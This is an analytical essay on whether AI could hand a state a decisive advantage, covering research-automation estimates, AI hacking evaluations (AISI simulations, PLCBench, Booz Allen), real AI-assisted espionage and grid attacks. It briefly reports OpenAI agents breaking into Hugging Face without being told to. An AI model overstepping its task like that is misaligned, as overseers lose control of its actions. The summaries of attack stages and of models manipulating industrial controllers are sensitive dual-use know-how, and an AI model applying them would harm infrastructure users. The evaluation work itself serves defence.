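Anthropic and OpenAI both say that AI now does a substantial part of their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's new R&D Automation Index, which uses ratings made by the company's own models. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that they had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

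AI can do a large share of research work without speeding up research by much. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 (the safety report it publishes with a new model) found no sustained doubling in the pace of research. In November, METR released a heavily redacted study of Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, the study claims that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Even if that is right, the speed-up would have to keep growing to produce an intelligence explosion.

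A cleaner but narrow test comes from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported in July that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised version. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, and two of the others made no real progress. METR estimates, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1%, so human labour was better value over most of the budget. The test predates GPT-6 Astra.

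Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have made the most direct attempt to work out whether the loop can sustain itself. Their condition is roughly this:

*return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1*

They set the first term at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the ECI. With these values, the loop sustains itself if one more ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

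They estimate that each point actually raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies could not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. An average of 15% a point would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

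This evidence is useful, but the result changes easily with the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would reduce the 9% figure to about 4%. However, they also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% figure. They also expect the return on each point to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models add. The loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but that could change within a few model generations.

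They also think any near-term acceleration is more likely to be narrow. AI might improve very quickly at tasks a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but slowly at everything else. Such a system would be well short of a superintelligence, but a government that controlled it might still gain a large advantage in cyberattack, where success is often easy to verify, and a much smaller one in work that depends on judgement or physical experiments.

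### Forecasts

Most published forecasts are about AGI or automated AI research, and few give a date for superintelligence. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Rendall and colleagues cite, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The researchers were asked to assume that science continues without major disruption, and they answered before most of the progress described above.

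More recent forecasts still differ by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and use a demanding definition, under which the AI must beat a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus, who use a different definition, expected the first general AI system in October 2032.

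People at AI companies tend to expect faster progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. But the successor might be only slightly better, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple its pace by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

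Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, now runs AI at Meta, which is trying to build superintelligence. In November 2026 he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving," according to Common Dreams. Common Dreams also quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein saying there is "no risk" of it. Neither gave a probability.

The 2023 survey is again the broadest source on what would happen after AGI. More than half of respondents thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely if companies keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. Those conditions may not hold. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least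 20 American data-centre projects.

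## Breaking into networks

There is more test evidence on cyberattacks than on any other part of the claim, because researchers can build a network, let an AI model attack it and measure how far the model gets. They can't run a similar test with a plague or a nuclear war.

### The stages of an operation

A state's hackers usually begin by looking for a flaw, either in the target's software or in how its staff use it. The most valuable kind is a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. The hackers then use a flaw or a stolen password to get into one computer. That computer is rarely the one they want, so they move from machine to machine, gaining permissions as they go. They have to stay hidden, sometimes for months, while they copy files or wait for an order to cause damage.

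AI probably helps most with finding software flaws. This is mostly a matter of reading code and testing guesses about it, and a government could run thousands of copies of a model on different programs at once. AI also makes trying to get into a network less work, since a model can write a different persuasive message to every employee of a foreign ministry. Moving through a network used to take a skilled person hours or days, and models can now do much of it in tests. There is far less evidence about whether models can stay hidden, because testing that requires defenders who are looking for the intruder.

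AI systems have only recently become able to join these stages together. In September 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) judged that they had "only nascent capabilities" to carry out complex operations by themselves, but that judgment was out of date within seven months.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with human hackers for RAND and reached the conclusion in their title, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. A state with a serious hacking force doesn't need help at that level, but it never has enough experts. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, thinks this shortage is the main reason cyberattacks have rarely had the broad, lasting effects that people have long predicted. He also blames the difficulty of predicting what an attack will do and secrecy rules that hinder planning. He expects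 AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. A government that now has to choose a few targets could then attack many at the same time.

### Tests on simulated networks

In the simpler hacking tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could do the expert-level versions before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on these 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

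Those tests measure one skill at a time. To see whether a model could carry out a whole attack, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", focuses on industrial equipment. AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

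| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The average number of steps completed is more informative. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is also a real advance, but the first version's failure there is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

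AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and AISI expects it would do better with more tokens. This favours governments, since a large state could easily use more computing power on one important target than AISI uses in a test.

AISI also measures time horizons for hacking, much as METR does for programming, but with an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, which means it grew nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI doesn't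 know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The tests behind these horizons, like METR's, have become too easy. Only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on these tasks to keep the results comparable. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

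The simulated networks are also much easier to attack than a government's real targets. AISI places the model inside the network at the start, so it does not have to break in. No defenders are watching, the usual security software is missing, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. A model that succeeds six times in ten can try again after a failure. In a real operation, a failed attempt may alert the victim and reveal which flaws the attacker knows about.

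AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can take over small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but can't say whether the model could beat good defences. AISI is now building simulations with active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues also want tests with active defenders, but warn that these cost more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

### Operations against real targets

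*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes the best-known real operation. Anthropic said with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

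This is close to what worries people, a government directing an AI system against foreign networks, but the results were modest. Most of the targets kept the hackers out, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret. An officer planning a military attack would have to check everything it reported. The account is Anthropic's own, and the models have improved a great deal since.

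In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* opens with the incident because it seemed to confirm some of the worst fears about AI hacking. The case is mainly about controlling AI agents, since nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, but the target was a real company.

OpenAI has given GPT-6 Astra the highest danger rating it uses for hacking, "Critical". Under the 2025 version of its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to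 Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach it. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", the level below, only that February.

The AISI simulations do not settle whether a model can defeat strong defences. The Critical rating is evidence on that question, but it is weaker than a published test because a company decides for itself when to apply the label and has good reason to apply it before it is certain. Axios reported that OpenAI would restrict the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

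### What General Rudd reportedly said

The most quoted evidence that AI can defeat strong defences is a remark attributed to General Joshua Rudd. He heads both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and Cyber Command, the US military's hacking force. On 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that, by Rudd's account, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. The Economist reported Warner's statement three days later in *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026).

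A week later, people on social media announced that the NSA had confirmed a breach. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* found no official NSA statement, only Warner's account of a private briefing. An essay in Persuasion nevertheless says that Rudd "confirmed" it. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, wrote that it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result "surely" depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

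Joshi was making an inference, but some later accounts treat it as a description of the test. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* describes Mythos working with "other defensive tools" in a simulated environment. It also dates the test to 11 June, the day Warner spoke. Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* suggests that the NSA used replicas of its networks, which is possible but seems to be a guess.

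In a second account, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press on 23 June that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, and that the model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports that Mythos found some of them within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) describes the test as a "red-team exercise", in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find their weaknesses, and nobody claims that an outsider got in.

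The two accounts differ on the most important point, because finding some flaws in a classified system is much less serious than breaking into almost all of them. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of new models, so he had a reason to choose the most striking version, while an official might want to play down weaknesses in government networks. Neither has said which systems were involved, whether anyone was defending them or whether Mythos started from inside.

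Governments normally keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so a foreign attacker would first have to reach them. If the agencies connected Mythos directly to these networks, they removed one of the main defences before the test began. The safest conclusion is that Mythos quickly found flaws in systems that the US government had tried hard to secure. That is alarming, but it doesn't show that a foreign government could have done the same from outside.

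The NSA may also want to use Mythos for attacks. Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers work inside the agency, adapting the model to its needs. Sources told the newspaper that the work could extend to breaking into networks in China and Iran.

### The "splendid first cyber strike"

States routinely break into foreign networks to spy. RAND's idea of a "splendid first cyber strike" is far more ambitious. In written testimony quoted by The Washington Times, Mitre described it as one that "completely disables a retaliatory cyber strike". The victim might still have its army, navy and nuclear missiles, so even a perfect strike of this kind would not by itself give the attacker a decisive military advantage.

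Disabling every network from which an enemy could retaliate would be very hard, and much harder than disabling almost all of them. As an invented example, suppose there are 50 separate networks and the attacker has a 95% chance of disabling each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about an 8% chance of disabling all 50. To raise that to 90%, it would need about a 99.8% chance against each network.

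Real networks are not independent, because many run the same software. One zero-day might open thirty of the fifty, which makes complete success more likely than calculated. Relying on that one flaw also makes the plan fragile, since the enemy could close all thirty by installing one update the week before the attack.

In a 2026 consultation on AI and cybersecurity, the US National Academies repeat the common argument that attackers have the advantage because defenders have to protect everything all the time, while an attacker only has to succeed once. This is true of theft and espionage, but in a splendid first strike the attacker has to succeed everywhere, because the defender needs only one team with working computers to retaliate. Hackers are also easier to hide than missiles. They can work from rented machines in a third country, and they may have planted code in the attacker's networks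 years earlier.

The attacker also has to keep its preparations secret. Suppose it breaks into the 50 networks six months in advance, and the enemy has a 1% chance each month of discovering each intrusion. The chance that all 50 stay hidden is about 5%. A single discovery could lead the enemy to search the other networks.

A superintelligence might avoid much of this risk by breaking in just before it attacks. If it could get into a well-defended network in hours, it would not have to hide there for months. Warner's version of the Mythos test would therefore matter a great deal if somebody confirmed it against live defenders.

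But speed doesn't solve the problem Sulmeyer raises of predicting an attack's effects. The attacker can't rehearse on the enemy's real networks without risking discovery, so it has to rely on a model of them. A superintelligence could build a much better model than people can, but it would not know about a backup system that left no trace in anything it had read. A general who started a war relying on the attack would have to trust the superintelligence's assurance that its model was complete.

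The victim might also respond outside cyberspace. A nuclear power whose networks suddenly failed could reasonably fear that missiles were next, and might prepare to launch its own. An attacker might try to prevent that by disabling nuclear command as well, but this is a separate and harder problem. A country could also lose the contest in cyberspace and still have more drones or better-hidden forces. MIT SSP's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* describes a January 2026 report on AI and warfare in which RAND analysts, including Zachary Burdette, examined four military competitions. Cyber offence against defence is only one of them, and two of the others are quantity against quality and hiding against finding.

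Present systems have been shown to find flaws quickly. If the AISI trend continues, it is fairly plausible that future systems could take over many well-defended networks, but this is an extrapolation. It is still an assumption that a strike could leave a major power unable to respond.

### The case for the defence

The same models can find flaws so that people can fix them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, which grew to about 200 organisations in 15 countries. IBTimes UK reports that the model found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. One flaw Mythos found in the operating system OpenBSD had been there for 27 years. When a company fixes a flaw, any government that had been keeping it secret for its own use can no longer exploit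 it.

Once a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a repair and check that it doesn't break anything, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. AI can speed up the writing and checking, but a hospital or ministry may take months to install the repair.

Several groups expect AI to benefit defenders eventually, usually with conditions. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) summarises the National Academies' view that the danger will rise in the near term, but that AI can improve security in the long run with enough investment and coordination. The Irregular Warfare Initiative also expects attackers to gain first, and defenders to gain later because AI will make intruders easier to detect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that defenders can slow attackers down and make them work harder at each step. It thinks defenders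 could gain more from AI than attackers do, but only if AI performs defensive tasks reliably and defenders keep up with new flaws and tactics.

Researchers don't agree on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage now. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars lean towards attackers but have reached no consensus, and it doesn't predict who will have the advantage in future. CNAS thinks attackers have long had structural advantages, but that up to 2025 AI had helped defenders more than attackers.

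The long-run argument works best when both sides have similar models, and the claim about a government-controlled superintelligence assumes that they don't. Suppose an important program has 1,000 serious flaws. The defender's model finds 950, and the defender fixes them all. The attacker's better model finds 990, so at least 40 of those are still open, and the defender doesn't know they exist. A modest lead in finding flaws can therefore leave the attacker with some to exploit even after a very thorough clean-up, though the attacker still has to get past monitoring and other barriers.

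Governments can also decide who gets the better model. On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic turned them off for everyone. *Donald Trump's blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* reports that allied countries had spent months arranging access to Mythos for their banks and government agencies. They kept Mythos Preview, but even the UK's AISI lost access to the newer version. The Economist puts China about a year behind the United States in AI. At AISI's February rate, a year's lead in hacking would let a country's models complete tasks nearly six times as long, though nobody knows how much that would help against a country expecting an attack.

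Isolation helps the weaker side because it doesn't depend on having the better model. However good an AI system is at hacking, it can't send commands to a computer that has no connection to anything it can reach. Someone has to carry the code inside or tamper with equipment before delivery. Intelligence agencies have long done both, but each operation needs people, takes time and can go wrong, so a government couldn't easily attack hundreds of isolated networks this way at once. Isolation is also inconvenient, because people want to read data and control machines remotely. Operators of power stations and waterworks have often connected old equipment for that reason, and some of it is very hard to update.

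## From intrusion to physical damage in power, water and other infrastructure

A hacker who has broken into a power company's network may still be unable to cut off anyone's electricity. *Industrial control systems* run the equipment in power stations, pipelines, water works and factories, and these are usually not the computers that handle email and billing. An attacker has to reach those systems, learn what they control and make something fail for long enough to hurt people.

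### Why access is not damage

Most of these systems rely on small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers. In a water tank, for example, a controller continuously reads the water level from a sensor, compares it with the level the operators want, and opens or closes a valve. If an attacker changes a number in the controller, the change may have no effect on the tank, or the controller may soon change the number back.

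Sites also differ. Two waterworks of the same size may have equipment from different makers and software written by different contractors, so an attack that works on one may not work on the other.

Dangerous processes usually have separate safety equipment too, some of it purely mechanical, such as a valve that opens when pressure gets too high. In 2017, hackers got malicious code known as Triton into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The plant lost production when the system detected a fault and shut equipment down, but there was no explosion.

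People can often run the equipment by hand, so an attack that stops operators from monitoring or controlling it remotely may not interrupt the service. If the service does stop, operators can usually restart it within hours or days, unless the attack has broken something that is hard to replace.

### What past attacks did

| Attack | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | Damaged roughly 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Iran replaced them within months |
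| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | One to six hours |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power | About an hour |
| NotPetya, worldwide, June 2017 | Wiped computers; about $10 billion in damage | Days to weeks at the worst-hit companies |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, May 2021 | Stopped a pipeline that carries almost half the East Coast's fuel | About five days |
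| Small British generator, July 2026 | Generator went offline; nobody lost power | Four days |

Stuxnet is the clearest proof that code can destroy machinery. It changed the speed of centrifuges at a single site while showing the operators normal readings. The attack required detailed knowledge of that site and probably years of preparation, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, two of the world's most capable states.

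US prosecutors later charged Russian military officers over both attacks on the Ukrainian grid. In 2015, the hackers cut the power remotely, wiped computers and flooded a company's phone lines with calls. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours, but the control centres still weren't working normally two months later. The 2016 attack was more automated. The security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had probably hoped to cause lasting damage to equipment, but part of the attack failed.

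NotPetya and the Colonial attack caused harm without touching industrial controls. Russian military hackers released NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk. It did more economic damage than any other attack in the table because its makers didn't have to tailor it to each victim, but for the same reason they couldn't confine it to Ukraine. At Colonial, criminals locked the business computers, and the company itself shut down the pipeline.

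In February 2024, US agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group named by Microsoft, had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had stayed inside some of them for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. China denies this. If the agencies are right, a state has shown that it can get access and keep it. But the group hasn't caused any publicly known outage, so the case provides little evidence of how much damage China could do with that access.

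In July 2026, hackers disrupted American water works in at least seven states. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) reports that more than 30 of the affected systems were in Minnesota. Some places lost water pressure or had flooding. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* adds that some utilities had to run equipment by hand for a sustained period or tell customers to boil their water. The attackers targeted controllers that utilities had connected directly to the internet, so they may not have needed much skill. Press reports blamed Iran, but investigators had not reached a conclusion.

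The British generator stopped the same month, reportedly for four days. A former government adviser quoted in Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) thought that could be quite a quick recovery, depending on how serious the attack was. In Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026), the energy minister calls the generator "tiny" and says there was no threat to the wider grid. Britain has not officially blamed Iran.

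The best recent example of a government using such an attack in a military operation might be the blackout in Caracas on 3 January 2026, when US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) attributes the blackout to hackers manipulating industrial control systems and rules out bombed transmission towers. Unnamed US officials told the New York Times that hackers had cut the power in Caracas and restored it a few minutes later. But according to SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated*, some neighbourhoods near the military base where the troops seized Maduro had no power for up to three days.

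However, photographs and other accounts from Caracas show heavy physical damage to at least three substations. Experts told CyberScoop that this damage alone could explain the outages. SecurityWeek also notes earlier suggestions that the United States used a "blackout bomb", which short-circuits power equipment with graphite. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, says that nobody outside the operation knows what Cyber Command contributed, and that Venezuela's infrastructure was already precarious. When one neighbourhood loses power for three days and the rest of the city gets it back in minutes, a broken substation seems a likelier cause of the long outage than hacked software. The officials' account may still be true of the shorter outages elsewhere.

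### What AI models have done in tests

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. The researchers had built special tools for the model and told it which attacks to reproduce, so the gain was mainly in speed.

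Newer models can also write attack plans. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten models information about an industrial target, the attacker's existing access and the attacker's goal. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best models produced a workable plan about nine times out of ten. According to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, the other three leading commercial models succeeded in only 18 to 32% of attempts. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have, and Frenos tested the plans only in simulation.

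An attack plan can fail if the equipment doesn't respond as expected. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out attacks on four real commercial controllers connected to four simulated industrial processes, such as a heated tank. The agents were given a harmful goal, a description of the process and network access to a controller. They had to work out everything else, including how to communicate with the controller. To succeed, they had to hold the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds.

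The five models succeeded in 75 of 240 attempts. In 98 of the failures, the agent never got the controller to return any valid data. In 62, it affected the process but couldn't keep it in the harmful state. The other five failures fell between those two points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts, compared with 37 of 192 for the other four models combined.

Zhou and colleagues then made the agents' task easier in two ways. When every process used the same standard interface, the agents reached the process in all 60 attempts but achieved the goal in only half. So unfamiliar equipment slows the models down, but physics and control logic are a separate obstacle. In another set of attempts, the agents received more information about what was happening inside the process. Among attempts in which they changed something relevant, the success rate rose from 44% to 64%. A government's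 spies might be able to supply such information.

Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the harmful states would break equipment, how a whole plant would respond, or whether human operators would step in. Thirty seconds is also a short time, and a tank that is slightly too full for that long may do no harm.

Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, ran a broader test in a laboratory built to resemble a factory, with hundreds of devices. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the AI models met all eight objectives, including taking control of a robotic arm and moving it. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to operating inside the control area. A single compromised gateway was enough to reach 14 devices, and the model identified that it could command them while showing operators false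 information.

Security tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and a setting on a motor prevented a remote start. But the models often found another way. The rules required them to pause for human approval before taking any physical action. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits from alarming results. Moving one arm is also much easier than disabling a factory that engineers are trying to keep running.

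More independent evidence comes from Cooling Tower, the UK AI Security Institute's industrial simulation. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed it. GPT-5.5 failed on the ordinary computer steps that come before the industrial ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

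A real attempt to reach the water equipment at a utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico failed. The attackers used Claude and OpenAI's models against several Mexican government organisations in 2025 and 2026. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude identified, without being told, that one system might lead to the water equipment. Dragos, which investigated, found that AI made known methods of attacking industrial systems much faster but produced no new ones.

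AI agents have pushed simulated processes into harmful states and moved real laboratory equipment. Concluding that they could soon shut down a poorly protected waterworks goes beyond this evidence, though probably not far. Concluding that they could break expensive equipment at a well-run power station goes much further.

### How an outage kills people

People who depend on electrical equipment at home, such as ventilators, are most at risk in the first hours of a blackout. Others die in accidents, or from carbon monoxide poisoning because they run a generator indoors. Heat and cold kill more people as the outage continues, especially old people.

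After a few days without power, failures in other services matter more. Water works need electricity to treat and pump water, and sewage works need it to keep waste out of rivers and streets. Hospitals have generators, but many keep only a few days' fuel on site, and fuel depots and petrol stations need power for their pumps. Shops lose refrigerated food and can't take card payments. Mobile phone masts run out of battery, which makes deliveries harder to arrange. If this went on for weeks, people could die from contaminated water, untreated illness and eventually hunger.

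Short outages kill relatively few people. In August 2003, a fault cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, most of them for less than two days. A later study estimated about 90 additional deaths in New York City.

Puerto Rico is a better guide to a long outage. Hurricane Maria knocked out its whole grid in September 2017, and the power company took about eleven months to reconnect the last homes. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February, in a population of about 3.3 million. At the same rate, a country of 340 million would lose about 300,000 people.

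That figure could be too high, since the hurricane also destroyed homes and roads and the blackout didn't cause all of the deaths. But it could also be too low. Puerto Rico received fuel, generators and thousands of workers from the mainland, and many of its people left. A large country that lost power everywhere would have no unaffected region to send such help. Even so, 300,000 is far below the hundreds of millions of people a large nuclear war could kill directly.

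### Days or months

The British government's planning scenario for a cyberattack on electricity, the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, is fairly optimistic about restoring power. In it, engineers reconnect small areas within hours and much of the demand within a few days, and full restoration takes up to a week. But critical services could take several months to recover, depending on the damage, and a sophisticated attack could slow recovery.

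A long outage would probably require the loss of equipment that is hard to replace, such as large transformers, which change the voltage so that electricity can travel long distances. One can weigh several hundred tonnes and may need special rail wagons or road vehicles to move it. Manufacturers build most of them to order, and in 2024 American buyers were waiting roughly 80 to 210 weeks for delivery.

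Suppose an attack destroys 300 large transformers in a country that has 60 suitable spares and can obtain 120 new ones a year. After using the spares, the country would need two years to replace the other 240. If the attack destroyed only ten, there would be enough spares, and the delay would depend on how fast crews could move and install them.

Even if replacing the transformers takes two years, electricity can return sooner. Engineers can route power around a broken substation, and a grid that can meet only half of normal demand can still supply waterworks and hospitals while everyone else gets a few hours of power a day. Russia began bombing Ukraine's grid in October 2022 and caused long blackouts that winter, but repair crews repeatedly got the system working again.

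There is also little evidence that a cyberattack could destroy hundreds of transformers. In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator through its controls, which showed that power equipment can be damaged this way, but no publicly known cyberattack has destroyed a large transformer. One could extrapolate from the Ukrainian attacks to a regional outage lasting days, but it is an assumption that code alone could cause a national outage lasting several months.

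### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

People who argue that losing the power grid would be as bad as a nuclear war often say it would kill up to 90% of Americans within a year. They usually attribute the figure to the EMP Commission, which Congress set up to study electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can burn out electronics.

The figure appears to come from a novel. At a House hearing in July 2008, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described the manuscript of *One Second After*, in which most Americans die after an electromagnetic pulse. He asked William Graham, the commission's chairman, whether 90% of the population dying was realistic. Graham said he thought the figure was in the correct range, but that the country had no experience of losing its infrastructure. He reasoned that about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, could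 survive in a mostly rural economy. The commission's 2008 report on infrastructure warned that many people could die but gave no such percentage.

Graham estimated how many people the country could support if it never recovered its infrastructure. A prediction of deaths from an outage would instead have to allow for repairs, rationing, food stocks, imports and people moving to places that still have power. No published model includes these things and produces a figure of 90%, which is also a thousand times the death rate in Puerto Rico.

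An electromagnetic pulse is a poor model for a cyberattack. A pulse could damage vehicles and pumps that have no network connection, while a cyberattack depends on computers the attacker can access. The effects of a pulse are also disputed. In 2019, the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, concluded that one high-altitude explosion could black out several states but probably not the whole country. Former members of the commission rejected that conclusion.

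If a country had no electricity and no outside help for a year, millions of deaths would be plausible, because modern cities can't supply enough water and food without power. The weak part of the argument is the assumption that an attacker could keep the power off for that long.

### What a superintelligence would change

The most important change would probably be the number of sites a government could attack at once. If designing an attack for one site takes 20 specialists a year, designing attacks for 500 sites would take 10,000 specialist-years, more than any state is likely to have available. A government with a million copies of a competent AI specialist would have enough to tailor an attack to each site. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a CNAS report, expects that fully automated attacks could run at machine speed and scale, and gives supporting an invasion as one possible use. It also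 warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for everything they have to protect, while attackers can concentrate it on a few targets.

The idea that a superintelligence could tailor attacks to many sites is extrapolated from present tests. Such attacks would require information about each site as well as intelligence. If a contractor changed the wiring in 2009 and didn't update the drawings, even a superintelligence might have to discover the change by watching how the equipment responds. It could do this far faster than a person, but a wrong guess might alert the operators or only shut the equipment down.

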